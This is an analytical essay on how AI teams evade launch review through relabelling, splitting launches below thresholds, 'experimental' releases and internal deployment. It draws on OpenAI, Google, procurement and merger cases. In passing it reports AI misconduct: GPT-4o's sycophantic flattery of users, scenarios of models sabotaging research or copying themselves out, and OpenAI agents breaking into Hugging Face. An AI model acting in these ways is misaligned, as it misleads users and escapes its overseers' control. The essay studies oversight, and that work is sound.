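But a model can beat its predecessors at coding and still be less capable overall than its developer's best model. OpenAI published a system card that month for o3, its stronger reasoning model. If the company had already studied a more capable system, a second full report might have added little. OpenAI's head of safety systems later defended the decision on roughly these lines. Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, a summary of a later TechCrunch article, reports the argument that GPT-4.1's safety considerations were substantial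 but different from those for frontier models.

By then, OpenAI had added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT because users asked for it, though it had planned to offer the model only to developers building their own software, VentureBeat reported. A wider audience changes who might get hurt, so a careful reviewer would have wanted to look at the exemption again, even though the model was no more capable and "not a frontier model" could still be true. OpenAI kept the classification and launched a web page for publishing its safety test results more often.

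OpenAI's decision not to classify GPT-4.1 as a frontier model was probably defensible, because "frontier" is a relative term and GPT-4.1 was behind o3. However, outsiders had no good way to check, because the test results that would have settled the question would normally appear in the system card, which OpenAI didn't publish. The dispute was about that missing document, and OpenAI's statement doesn't imply that the model skipped internal testing, so it would be wrong to count GPT-4.1 as a proven bypass.

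### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a rule

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026, concerned safeguards as well as publication. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself acts deceptively or sabotages research. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before deploying the model.

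The allegation matters legally because California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that violations could cost a company millions of dollars. The state Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

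OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant that a model used inside the company needs these safeguards only if High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

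Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

OpenAI's reading makes sense given the rule's purpose. A model that can break into computers but loses track of its plan after an hour is less likely to sabotage a research programme than one that can keep going for weeks. But a company that interprets its own rule can narrow the rule instead of renaming the work, which may have the same effect on review.

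### Questions that separate relabelling from fair classification

GPT-5.3-Codex is a good case for a reviewer to practise on because OpenAI published so much about it. The reviewer can test the classification that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

A safety team can first check whether the product team describes the work in the same way to everyone. Boeing employees did not, choosing one description for colleagues and another for outsiders. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI introduced the model as suited to "long-running tasks" and wrote in the cybersecurity section that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Yet in the section on misalignment, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of the long-range autonomy that sabotage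 would require.

These statements can be reconciled, because working for hours on an assigned task is different from planning and hiding a sabotage campaign. The model also solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations by the security company Irregular. But if there are two kinds of autonomy, the reviewer needs to know where the boundary between them is.

The safety team can then ask what result would have put the work in the other category. A product team that classified its work fairly should be able to name one. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests a model on tasks it carries out by typing commands, so it is hard to see what score would have changed its classification.

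The reviewer should also check whether the company applies safeguards when the evidence about a risk is inconclusive. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level in cybersecurity, but it applied the High safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. For autonomy, however, it treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to require safeguards. A company might have good grounds for using two standards, such as a large difference in the likely harm, but it should have to state them.

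An interpretation also deserves more trust if somebody wrote it down before anyone knew which launch it would exempt. OpenAI published its clarification in the same document that announced the High rating. That doesn't prove the company invented the interpretation for this model, since people often discover that a rule is unclear only when they first have to apply it, but the company did have a finished product waiting when it published the clarification.

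A reviewer can then check which protections the label removes. If the team would have taken the same precautions under either label, the dispute is mostly about words. In this case the label mattered, because OpenAI would have needed stronger protections under the Midas Project's interpretation. OpenAI was monitoring most internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment.

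The last question is who knew about the classification and could object to it. OpenAI does best on this question. The Safety Advisory Group took part in the decision, and the company published both its interpretation and the weakness of its tests, which let critics attack them within days. A team trying to avoid review would be unlikely to do that. Given these answers, a reviewer would have little reason to accuse OpenAI of hiding anything, but good reason to reject the classification until the company had set a test for long-range autonomy that the model could fail.

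## Recognising a launch split into pieces below the threshold

A team can avoid review by splitting its launch, even if it describes each piece accurately. Suppose a company requires safety review of any project that takes 100 or more days of staff time. One team plans a 190-day project that will let an assistant buy things for customers. It instead files two 95-day projects, one to let the assistant fill a shopping basket and one to let it use a saved payment card. Both forms are accurate and neither project reaches 100 days, so no reviewer considers an assistant that can choose a product and pay for it.

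Any numerical threshold tempts teams to stay just below it, because the burden of review jumps at that point. A 100-day project waits four weeks for review and a 99-day project doesn't, though the two are about equally risky. The team also usually supplies the number that is compared with the threshold.

Small steps are often the safest way to release software, because staged rollouts limit the harm from a fault and making one change at a time shows which change caused it. Sloss described developers who divided their products to escape launch reviews, but a careful team's release log could look much the same. A reviewer who sees ten small releases therefore can't tell from their size whether the team is avoiding review. The reviewer can learn more by asking whether anyone assesses the combined change before it reaches all users, and what result at one stage would stop the next. A team that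 releases in stages for safety should be able to answer both questions.

### The bunching test

A single project just below a threshold proves nothing, but many such projects might indicate that teams are splitting launches to avoid review. Bunching is an excess of cases just below a threshold, with a shortage just above it. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the method, describes how economists developed the test for it in studies of taxation and have since applied it to other rules.

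Suppose the company sorts its past projects into ten-day bands. Without the review rule, it would expect about 20 projects in each band near the threshold. It finds 38 projects of 90 to 99 days, 18 more than expected, and 6 of 100 to 109 days, 14 fewer than expected. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, because if the counts varied at random around 20, about two-thirds of bands would hold between 16 and 24 projects.

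The difficult number is the 20, because nobody can observe what teams would have done without the rule. Researchers estimate it in three main ways:

- They fit a smooth curve to the bands further from the threshold and read off what it predicts for the bands nearby. This can mislead if people prefer round numbers, since a manager guessing at a project's length is more likely to say 100 days than 97.
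- They count the projects in the same bands before the rule existed. This works if the mix of projects hasn't changed for some other reason.
- They count the projects of similar teams that face a different threshold. This works if the teams really are similar.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show what the teams did. They may have trimmed all 14 missing projects from just over 100 days to just under and halved two 190-day projects, which would add 18 projects to the lower band. Or they may have halved all 14, creating 28 projects of about 50 days each, and halved nine 190-day projects, which would also add 18 to the lower band. The teams would have split two projects in the first case and 23 in the second, but the counts just above and just below the threshold would be the same. Reviewers could look for the 28 extra projects further down, though these would be hard to spot if the teams had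 split the original projects unevenly.

The trimmed projects are also ambiguous. One team might get from 105 days to 95 by dropping its riskiest feature, and another by changing only the estimate. Both projects fall in the same band, so reviewers can learn from the test that the threshold is affecting what teams submit, but they have to read the projects to find out how.

### Contracts just below the value that requires open competition

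Governments have the same problem with procurement, and they keep much better records of their purchases than most companies keep of their launch reviews. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform of July 2006. It let officials choose which firms to invite to bid, as long as they invited at least five, but only for contracts that the officials themselves expected to be worth less than a set amount.

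A draft of the study, Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), uses data on more than 45,000 procurements between 2005 and 2010, worth about $52 billion. The researchers sorted them by value into bands of 250,000 koruna (about $12,500) and fitted a curve that left out the three bands just below each threshold. In construction, those three bands held 581 more contracts than the curve predicted, over nine times the number expected in a single band. The excess was 501 contracts for services and 282 for goods. The three excesses together made up about 11 percent of the contracts that officials awarded through the new procedure.

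The researchers then dropped the assumption of a smooth curve and compared the same bands before and after the reform. This gave smaller estimates, but the number of contracts in the last band below the threshold still rose by 156 percent in construction, 182 percent in services and 113 percent in goods. They also checked whether the government had simply started to need more projects of that size. If so, the spike in construction contracts should have moved up with inflation in building costs, but it stayed at the legal threshold between 2007 and 2010.

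The manipulation may also have caused harm, since manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to companies with anonymous owners. Czech companies could then issue shares that belonged to whoever physically held them, so an official could secretly own part of a firm he had invited to bid. According to the draft, anonymous firms also won at higher prices than firms with traceable owners. This looks like favouritism, but the researchers did not catch officials awarding contracts to themselves, and they accept that some may only have wanted to save time. Anonymous firms won 2.6 percent of all contracts in the data, so even at three times that rate, most of the clustered contracts would have gone to other companies.

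Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, tried to distinguish contracts that officials split from those they made smaller, using about 120,000 Colombian national government contracts from 2018 to March 2024. Colombia sets its thresholds according to each agency's annual budget, so two agencies of nearly the same size can face different ones. In 2019, an agency with a budget just below $30.84 million had to use a more complicated auction for purchases above $7,112. An agency with a budget just above that amount could use the simple auction up to about $11,000, so its purchases show what to expect around $7,112 without a threshold.

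At the lower of Colombia's two thresholds, the excess of contracts just below the threshold equalled 60 percent of the comparison agencies' contracts in the surrounding range, and the shortage above it equalled 57 percent. Splitting would have created additional contracts, so this near match suggests that officials mostly reduced the value of contracts instead. At the higher threshold, the excess was only 27 percent and the shortage 48 percent, so many contracts disappeared from above the threshold without reappearing just below it. Officials may have abandoned some of these purchases or split them into parts worth much less than the threshold.

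The researchers also searched for split purchases directly. They flagged contracts of the same type that one agency put out within seven days of each other, if their durations differed by less than a week and their values by no more than 30 percent. They call this method naive, since an official can defeat it by waiting a fortnight or making the parts unequal. A safety team could still run a similar search on a release log, looking for changes that one product team made to the same feature within a couple of months. This would also flag many innocent staged rollouts, so it is only a way to choose which releases to examine.

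Ivars and Olave Cruz found little harm from manipulation at the lower threshold, with no clear effect on the number of bidders, how often the same supplier won or how long the work took. This is a working paper with several checks still planned, but the contrast with the Czech results makes sense. Colombian officials had to hold an auction on either side of the threshold and couldn't pick the bidders, while Czech officials who stayed below theirs could choose whom to invite. How much a split matters at an AI company should likewise depend on what happens below the threshold, because a team that still gets a shorter review has avoided much less than one that gets none.

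Avoiding the rule can improve results. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) found that manipulation in Italian public works from 2000 to 2005 reduced the number of bidders, but also reduced delays and cost overruns. *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024) found that the freedom Hungarian officials gained below a threshold led to higher prices and less productive contractors. Coviello and colleagues think the quality of a country's institutions explains why such studies disagree. Officials use their freedom to hire either builders they trust or their friends, depending on how honest they are. Reviewers who find bunching should therefore check how the unreviewed projects turned out before they decide that the threshold is too high, because part of the review may not be worth much.

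### Mergers too small to report

American companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait before closing the deal. In 2001 Congress abruptly raised the main threshold from $10–15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to study what companies do when they no longer expect regulators to examine their mergers. He compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that still required notification, and mergers between competitors with other mergers.

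Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) puts the increase at about 324 a year. The larger deals showed no such change. Mostly, the companies were attempting small deals that they would not have tried if the agencies had been watching. They were not splitting larger deals. A company that raises its review threshold should expect something similar, because teams will propose work that they used to think wasn't worth putting through review.

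Wollmann couldn't use the bunching test because negotiators already liked the number that became the new threshold, $50 million. His data contained 293 deals at exactly that value, and 5 to 10 in each of the nearest $100,000 bands on either side. He also pointed out that the law explicitly forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification, and that the penalties are presumably very large.

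Companies apparently did it anyway. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) reports about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the threshold. The threshold now changes every year, which allows better checks than a fixed one would. A 2021 post of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that the cluster of deals moved with the threshold each year and that there was no cluster at the following year's threshold. There was also none among hotel and real estate deals, which never need notification. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all of these findings.

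The contracts suggest how companies kept the values down. Deals in the cluster were more likely to include earnouts, payments that depend on how the acquired business later performs and so leave room for judgement about what the deal is worth today. Buyers also paid less above the market price for private companies, and were more likely to keep the chief executive on afterwards. The companies seem to have reduced the official size of their deals without splitting them up. A product team could similarly make a launch look smaller by moving 20 days of work into a "maintenance" budget.

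A test like this works only on deals with a recorded value. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that about 60 percent of roughly 123,000 mergers had no published value, and that these became much more common after 2001 relative to mergers with one. He concluded that some companies were withholding the terms to avoid attention. If a release form lets teams leave the size of a launch blank, reviewers should start with the launches that have no size listed.

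The evidence of harm was weak at first. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the original study couldn't show that the additional mergers hurt anyone, which Wollmann acknowledged. The study counted two companies as competitors if they shared an industry code, and these codes are usually far broader than real markets. Stapp also noted that the agencies blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and nine after, too few to infer much about enforcement.

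Later work provides stronger evidence. Kepler and colleagues found that product prices rose after the acquisitions that clustered below the threshold. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* studied American dialysis clinics from 1996 to 2017. Patients need several treatments a week, so they go to a clinic nearby, and the only two clinics in an area may be worth a few million dollars each. After exempt acquisitions that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64 percent.

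Few of those clinic owners would have needed to manipulate anything, because their deals were already far below the threshold. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025) selected exempt mergers in which manipulation was unlikely, and still found less research spending and patenting afterwards than with reported mergers. The threshold was based on the price of a deal, but the harm depended on how many competitors were left. Staff time is an equally poor measure of danger in an AI product. A two-day change that gives a model access to a payment system may be more dangerous than a six-month redesign of the product's menus. A company that uses staff time to decide what gets reviewed could miss the two-day change even if no team split its projects.

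### Ten small updates to a model

Measuring risk directly is better, but a team can still avoid review by splitting a launch. Suppose a developer tests each version of its model for the ability to help with cyberattacks, and requires a full review if an update raises the score by 5 percent or more. A team releases ten updates, each of which raises the score by 3 percent. None of them triggers a full review, but the increases compound, so the final score is 34 percent higher than the original (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34).

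This happens because each comparison uses the previous version as its baseline. Compared with the last fully reviewed version, the second update would already show a 6.1 percent rise, so a rule that adds up successive changes would send it to the reviewers. The reviewers would need to keep that older version available and run the same test on both, since scores from different tests can't be compared this way.

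The team may not be trying to avoid review. Developers improve their models continually, and a team that releases whatever is ready each month could reach a 34 percent increase without noticing. Small increases are also easy to miss when repeated runs of the same model differ by 3 percent, because each of the ten updates will look like no change.

A cluster of updates at 4.8 or 4.9 percent would be more suspicious. Developers save many versions of a model during training, so a team could release the last one that stays under the trigger. But the bunching test needs a lot of cases. The Czech estimate for construction used 8,830 contracts, and a developer that releases 30 updates a year would need nearly 300 years to collect that many. Its reviewers will have to read individual cases instead, and they should look for parts that make little sense alone. An assistant that fills a basket but can't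 pay might be a useful product or only half of one. The team's planning documents will often show which it is, especially if they were written before the split and describe both halves under one name.

The 34 percent figure also depends on each change having the same effect in combination as it had alone, which OpenAI found in April 2025 is not always the case.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

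On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were using in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The company typically tested many small adjustments to a model separately, combined them, and then evaluated the result. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened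 the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The combined model did go through review. OpenAI ran automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, along with safety tests that could block a launch but mostly covered harm by malicious users. Expert staff talked to the model, and a small share of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions. The automated results were generally good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The company trusted the users' response over the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

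The failure was in what the review measured. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone split the update to get it under a threshold, and OpenAI tested the assembled model as well as its parts. OpenAI might have left out something embarrassing, but the account already admits to a bad decision.

It is still relevant to splitting because it shows how little a reviewer can learn from the parts. If harmless-looking changes can combine into a harmful model by accident, a team that submits them one at a time can have each approved in good faith and still release a model that no reviewer would have accepted as a whole. The A/B test also shows that a small first stage protects everyone else only if someone measures the right harm. OpenAI tried the model on a few people first, but it measured whether they liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery.

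By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, could now block a launch even when the only evidence was its testers' judgement, and it planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

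OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Afterwards it promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations, and it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Applied literally, this would require safety review even for corrected typos. The problem with this update was that OpenAI had judged its size by the change it intended, and the model's behaviour changed far more.

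## Experiments, previews and internal use that escape launch review

A review required only at public launch doesn't cover work that a team says hasn't launched yet. Teams can make that claim by calling the work "experimental", "preview", "beta" or "internal". If a team instead logs its launch as an "update", it is denying that the work needs review, and a reviewer can look at the product and disagree. Calling the launch an experiment concedes that the work will need review later, and the team can usually point to a later, more official release. Internal use may never lead to a launch. Google's definition of a launch requires an externally visible change, so it excludes a model used only inside the company, even if every employee uses it all day.

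### What separates an experiment from a launch

Companies have good reasons to review genuine experiments less strictly than launches. Some faults appear only when people use a product, so complete evidence of safety can't exist before a trial. A trial also usually does less harm than a launch because it reaches fewer people. If a fault deletes the mail of one customer in 1,000, it will probably affect at most one customer in a trial of 500, but about 5,000 in a release to 5 million.

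This reasoning is weaker for AI. A small trial limits the damage only if the harm stays with the users. If a model helps one of the 500 break into a hospital's computers, it harms patients who were not part of the trial. Small trials also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000, a trial with 500 customers has only about a 5 percent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 0.05).

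So lighter rules should go only to work that really is an experiment. A reviewer can ask the team for five things before the trial begins:

1. A question to answer. "Do customers notice when the assistant replies to the wrong person?" is a question. "Let's see how people like it" would fit any launch.
2. A cap on users, with a reason for the number. The team needs enough customers to answer its question, and that is rarely all of them.
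3. An end date, when the feature goes off unless somebody decides to keep it.
4. A way to reverse it. The team has to be able to turn the feature off and also repair what it did while it was on. A developer that lets people download a model, for instance, can't get the copies back.
5. A decision that depends on the result. The team should be able to name a result that would make it drop or change the feature.

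The decision that a trial is supposed to inform is probably the hardest part of the test to fake, because it shows up in the company's other plans. If the marketing department has already booked the launch event, the trial will have little effect on whether the product launches. A product can also fail parts of the test for innocent reasons. Google kept the word "beta" on Gmail from 2004 to 2009, perhaps out of habit, while tens of millions of people relied on it. A team that passes every part deserves a lighter review but still needs one. Microsoft also needed a review when it tried GPT-4 on users in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI.

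### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and called it experimental. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), called it the company's most intelligent model and reported that it had gone straight to first place on LMArena, where people vote between answers from unnamed models. Google published no model card, the document in which it describes a model's limitations and safety performance.

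Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had published no model card because the release was experimental. Doshi said these releases put a model out in a limited way to gather feedback before the production launch. Doshi also said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. (All Global News published a rewritten version of the TechCrunch article as *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*.)

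The release was a launch for the people using it, and it passes only one part of the test comfortably. The model ran on Google's own servers, so Google could withdraw or replace it at any time. But the test requires a question to answer, and gathering feedback is only a general purpose. Google limited the model to paying subscribers and developers for four days, then on March 29 began opening it to everyone who used the Gemini app. In the announcement, Google set no end date and promised prices for heavier commercial use within weeks, so it had evidently decided to sell the model before much feedback came in.

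Google also changed this version's label twice. It was experimental at release, but Google called it a "Preview" in the first card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which came out 22 days later, on April 16. Google released a new version on May 6. In a footnote to the revised card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google explained that the version it had been calling Preview was now "Experimental (03-25)".

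None of this suggests that Google skipped its internal tests. The label postponed publication, and as with GPT-4.1, the release is not a proven bypass of an internal gate. But the postponement could have been permanent, because Google publishes technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage, according to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*. A model that never leaves that stage would never get a report. Gemini 2.0 Pro never left it, as a footnote on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page confirms.

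Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called the Gemini release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory, but noted that OpenAI had also launched its Deep Research tool without a system card. Google soon handled a stronger system more carefully. Its *Gemini 2.5* update of May 2025 describes Deep Think, a mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before it answers. Google took extra time for safety evaluations and offered Deep Think to trusted testers first, which is much closer to a real experiment.

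It is less clear whether Google also broke its promises. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on April 9 that the missing card apparently violated commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in 2024. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that one governance expert called the six-page card "meager" when it appeared, and that Google called the accusation of broken commitments inaccurate. Google had promised to publish reports on its models, but without a deadline. Even PauseAI, an activist group that campaigned against Google over this release, argued only that the late card violated the spirit of one commitment, though it considered another explicitly broken because Google wouldn't say whether governments had helped to test the model.

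On August 29, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). (PauseAI's web page for the letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), lists 63.) The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they had tested each model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute was among those who had checked Gemini 2.5. It gave no dates, so readers couldn't tell whether the institute had seen the model before the public did.

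Google has done part of what the lawmakers wanted. It published a longer report on Gemini 2.5 in late June, before their letter, and later issued both a model card and a separate report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. But the outside testers of Gemini 3 were still anonymous, according to a complaint on the blog of AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

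A notorious Facebook experiment missed a different kind of review. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. It hid from one group some of their friends' posts containing positive words, and from another some containing negative words, then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in June 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand.

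This was a real experiment by most of the criteria above. It had a precise question, comparison groups and an end date. The number of users was very large but limited, and Facebook could restore their feeds at once. A decision that depended on the result is harder to name, and Facebook could not undo a week of slightly worse moods for users.

But an experiment on people is normally a reason for more review. American universities send such studies to an institutional review board, an ethics committee that checks, among other things, whether the participants have consented. Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Guillory had been a doctoral student there. Cornell's board concluded that it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment independently and the Cornell researchers had access only to the results, not to data about individuals. The federal rules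 on human research didn't bind Facebook, a private company, and Facebook had no equivalent review of its own.

Cornell's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the paper, which credits all three authors with designing the research, while the university described its researchers' early role as initial discussions. Even if Cornell's description is more accurate, its decision depended on who collected and held the data, and participants face the same risk whoever holds it. The authors argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy. In July 2014 the journal's editor published an expression of concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. That October, Facebook announced an internal panel to review research, with closer scrutiny of sensitive subjects.

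Google called a launch an experiment and so postponed the reporting that goes with a launch. Facebook ran a real experiment as ordinary company business, without the ethics review that experiments normally get. An AI company that reviews launches and research separately could easily miss projects in the same ways, so someone there should check for projects that have had neither review.

### Why a release gate can leave the riskiest use inside

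If Google adopted the lawmakers' definition of deployment, labeling a model "experimental" would no longer delay its safety report. But a model available only to employees would not count as deployed, and a model can stay internal for a long time. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still training the model, and more employees used it over time.

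METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes three dangers that testing a model before release does little to address. Someone could steal the model, employees could misuse it for ideological or practical reasons, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. The third could happen even during training. METR wants companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training it and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

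The internal version may also be more dangerous than the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research. An internal system might also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do on the company's servers.

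A strict release gate can make the problem worse. Suppose reviewers hold a model back for three months because it is too good at cyberattacks. If the gate covers only release, staff can use the model in the meantime, perhaps with fewer safeguards than customers would have had. In the cost model, the delay then hurts the company less, because it gets some of the benefit while it waits. This gives the team less reason to bypass the review, but the reviewers have only shifted the risk from public use to internal use, and more dangerous models may stay in internal use for longer.

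Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, discuss internal deployment at length in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They describe internally deployed systems as the ones outside researchers see and understand least, and point to a possible loophole in laws intended to control severe risks. They mainly fear that a company will use a model with bad goals to automate its research, and that a few people will gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing. These are scenarios rather than findings, and the researchers acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use their models internally.

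A reasonable reply is that internal use is smaller and easier to stop. A company knows who its employees are, can record what they do and can cut off their access within minutes, whereas a public model may have hundreds of millions of users, some of them criminals. METR accepts part of this argument, noting in a footnote that ending internal use also ends the risks from that use, but that a trained model is worth stealing even if nobody is using it. An internal gate can also hinder safety work, because most of the people who study a new model's safety are employees, who need to use it before they can find its faults.

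The reply is convincing for employees who type questions into a chat window, but less convincing for agents. One engineer can run hundreds of agents, so the number of users is a poor measure of how much the model is doing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions the incident as an example of what can go wrong when companies race. Switching a model off doesn't remove the code it has already written or undo its work on the next model. Somebody also has to notice the problem, and internal use doesn't produce the user complaints and press reports that follow a public release.

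The five-part test also helps here. If 20 engineers try a new model for two weeks to learn whether it can review code, and they will stop using it if it can't, that is an experiment. Once half the company depends on the model, it has in effect launched. Kwon and Casper point out that there may be no single moment when an experiment becomes a launch, because staff gradually give a model more tasks and more permissions. Waiting for someone to announce an internal launch could therefore delay review for a long time.

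### Rules that now cover internal use

Several laws and policies now reach inside AI companies. The first three rows of this table draw on Kwon and Casper's comparison.

| Rule | What developers must do about internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Assess the catastrophic risks, review the assessment when deciding to use a frontier model "extensively", and send the state a confidential summary every quarter | "Extensively" has no definition |
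| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same, and also register with the state | The same, and it covers only models with some connection to New York |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even for an unreleased model | Detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
| Anthropic's trial wait | Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Anthropic decides which models and which research count |

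SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so the reports companies must publish still cover only external releases. For internal use, a company must explain in its published framework how it assesses catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These requirements improve on a gate that covers only release, but the state receives summaries rather than test results, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the law for checking them.

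The company also decides how large a change to a model requires new disclosures to the state. Kwon and Casper point out that daily fine-tuning could therefore add up in the same way as the ten small updates. Outsiders don't even have a release log to read.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would forbid developers to deploy advanced systems that don't comply with its requirements. But it defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a noncompliant system internally for years without triggering the ban.

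Lawyers disagree about how far the EU AI Act covers internal deployment, and the code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, depends on the answer. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment, but its wording on the underlying models refers only to placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper think that most internal models are covered anyway, because one of the Act's explanatory recitals counts a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system in service. Pistillo considers the question open. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. A company might try to claim that exemption for a model that speeds up its own AI research, though Kwon and Casper argue that commercial product development shouldn't qualify.

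Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only rule in the table that bars a particular internal use of a finished model for a fixed time. After training each model that "advances the frontier", the company waits 14 days before using it for research intended to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei presented the wait as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic may lengthen its own, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

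In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, though Lifland describes these estimates as highly uncertain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown.

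A waiting period also doesn't amount to a review unless somebody tests the model during it and has the authority to extend it if the results are bad. Amodei's proposals for legislation go further. They would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they began to use a new frontier model internally, and would let the government block that use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

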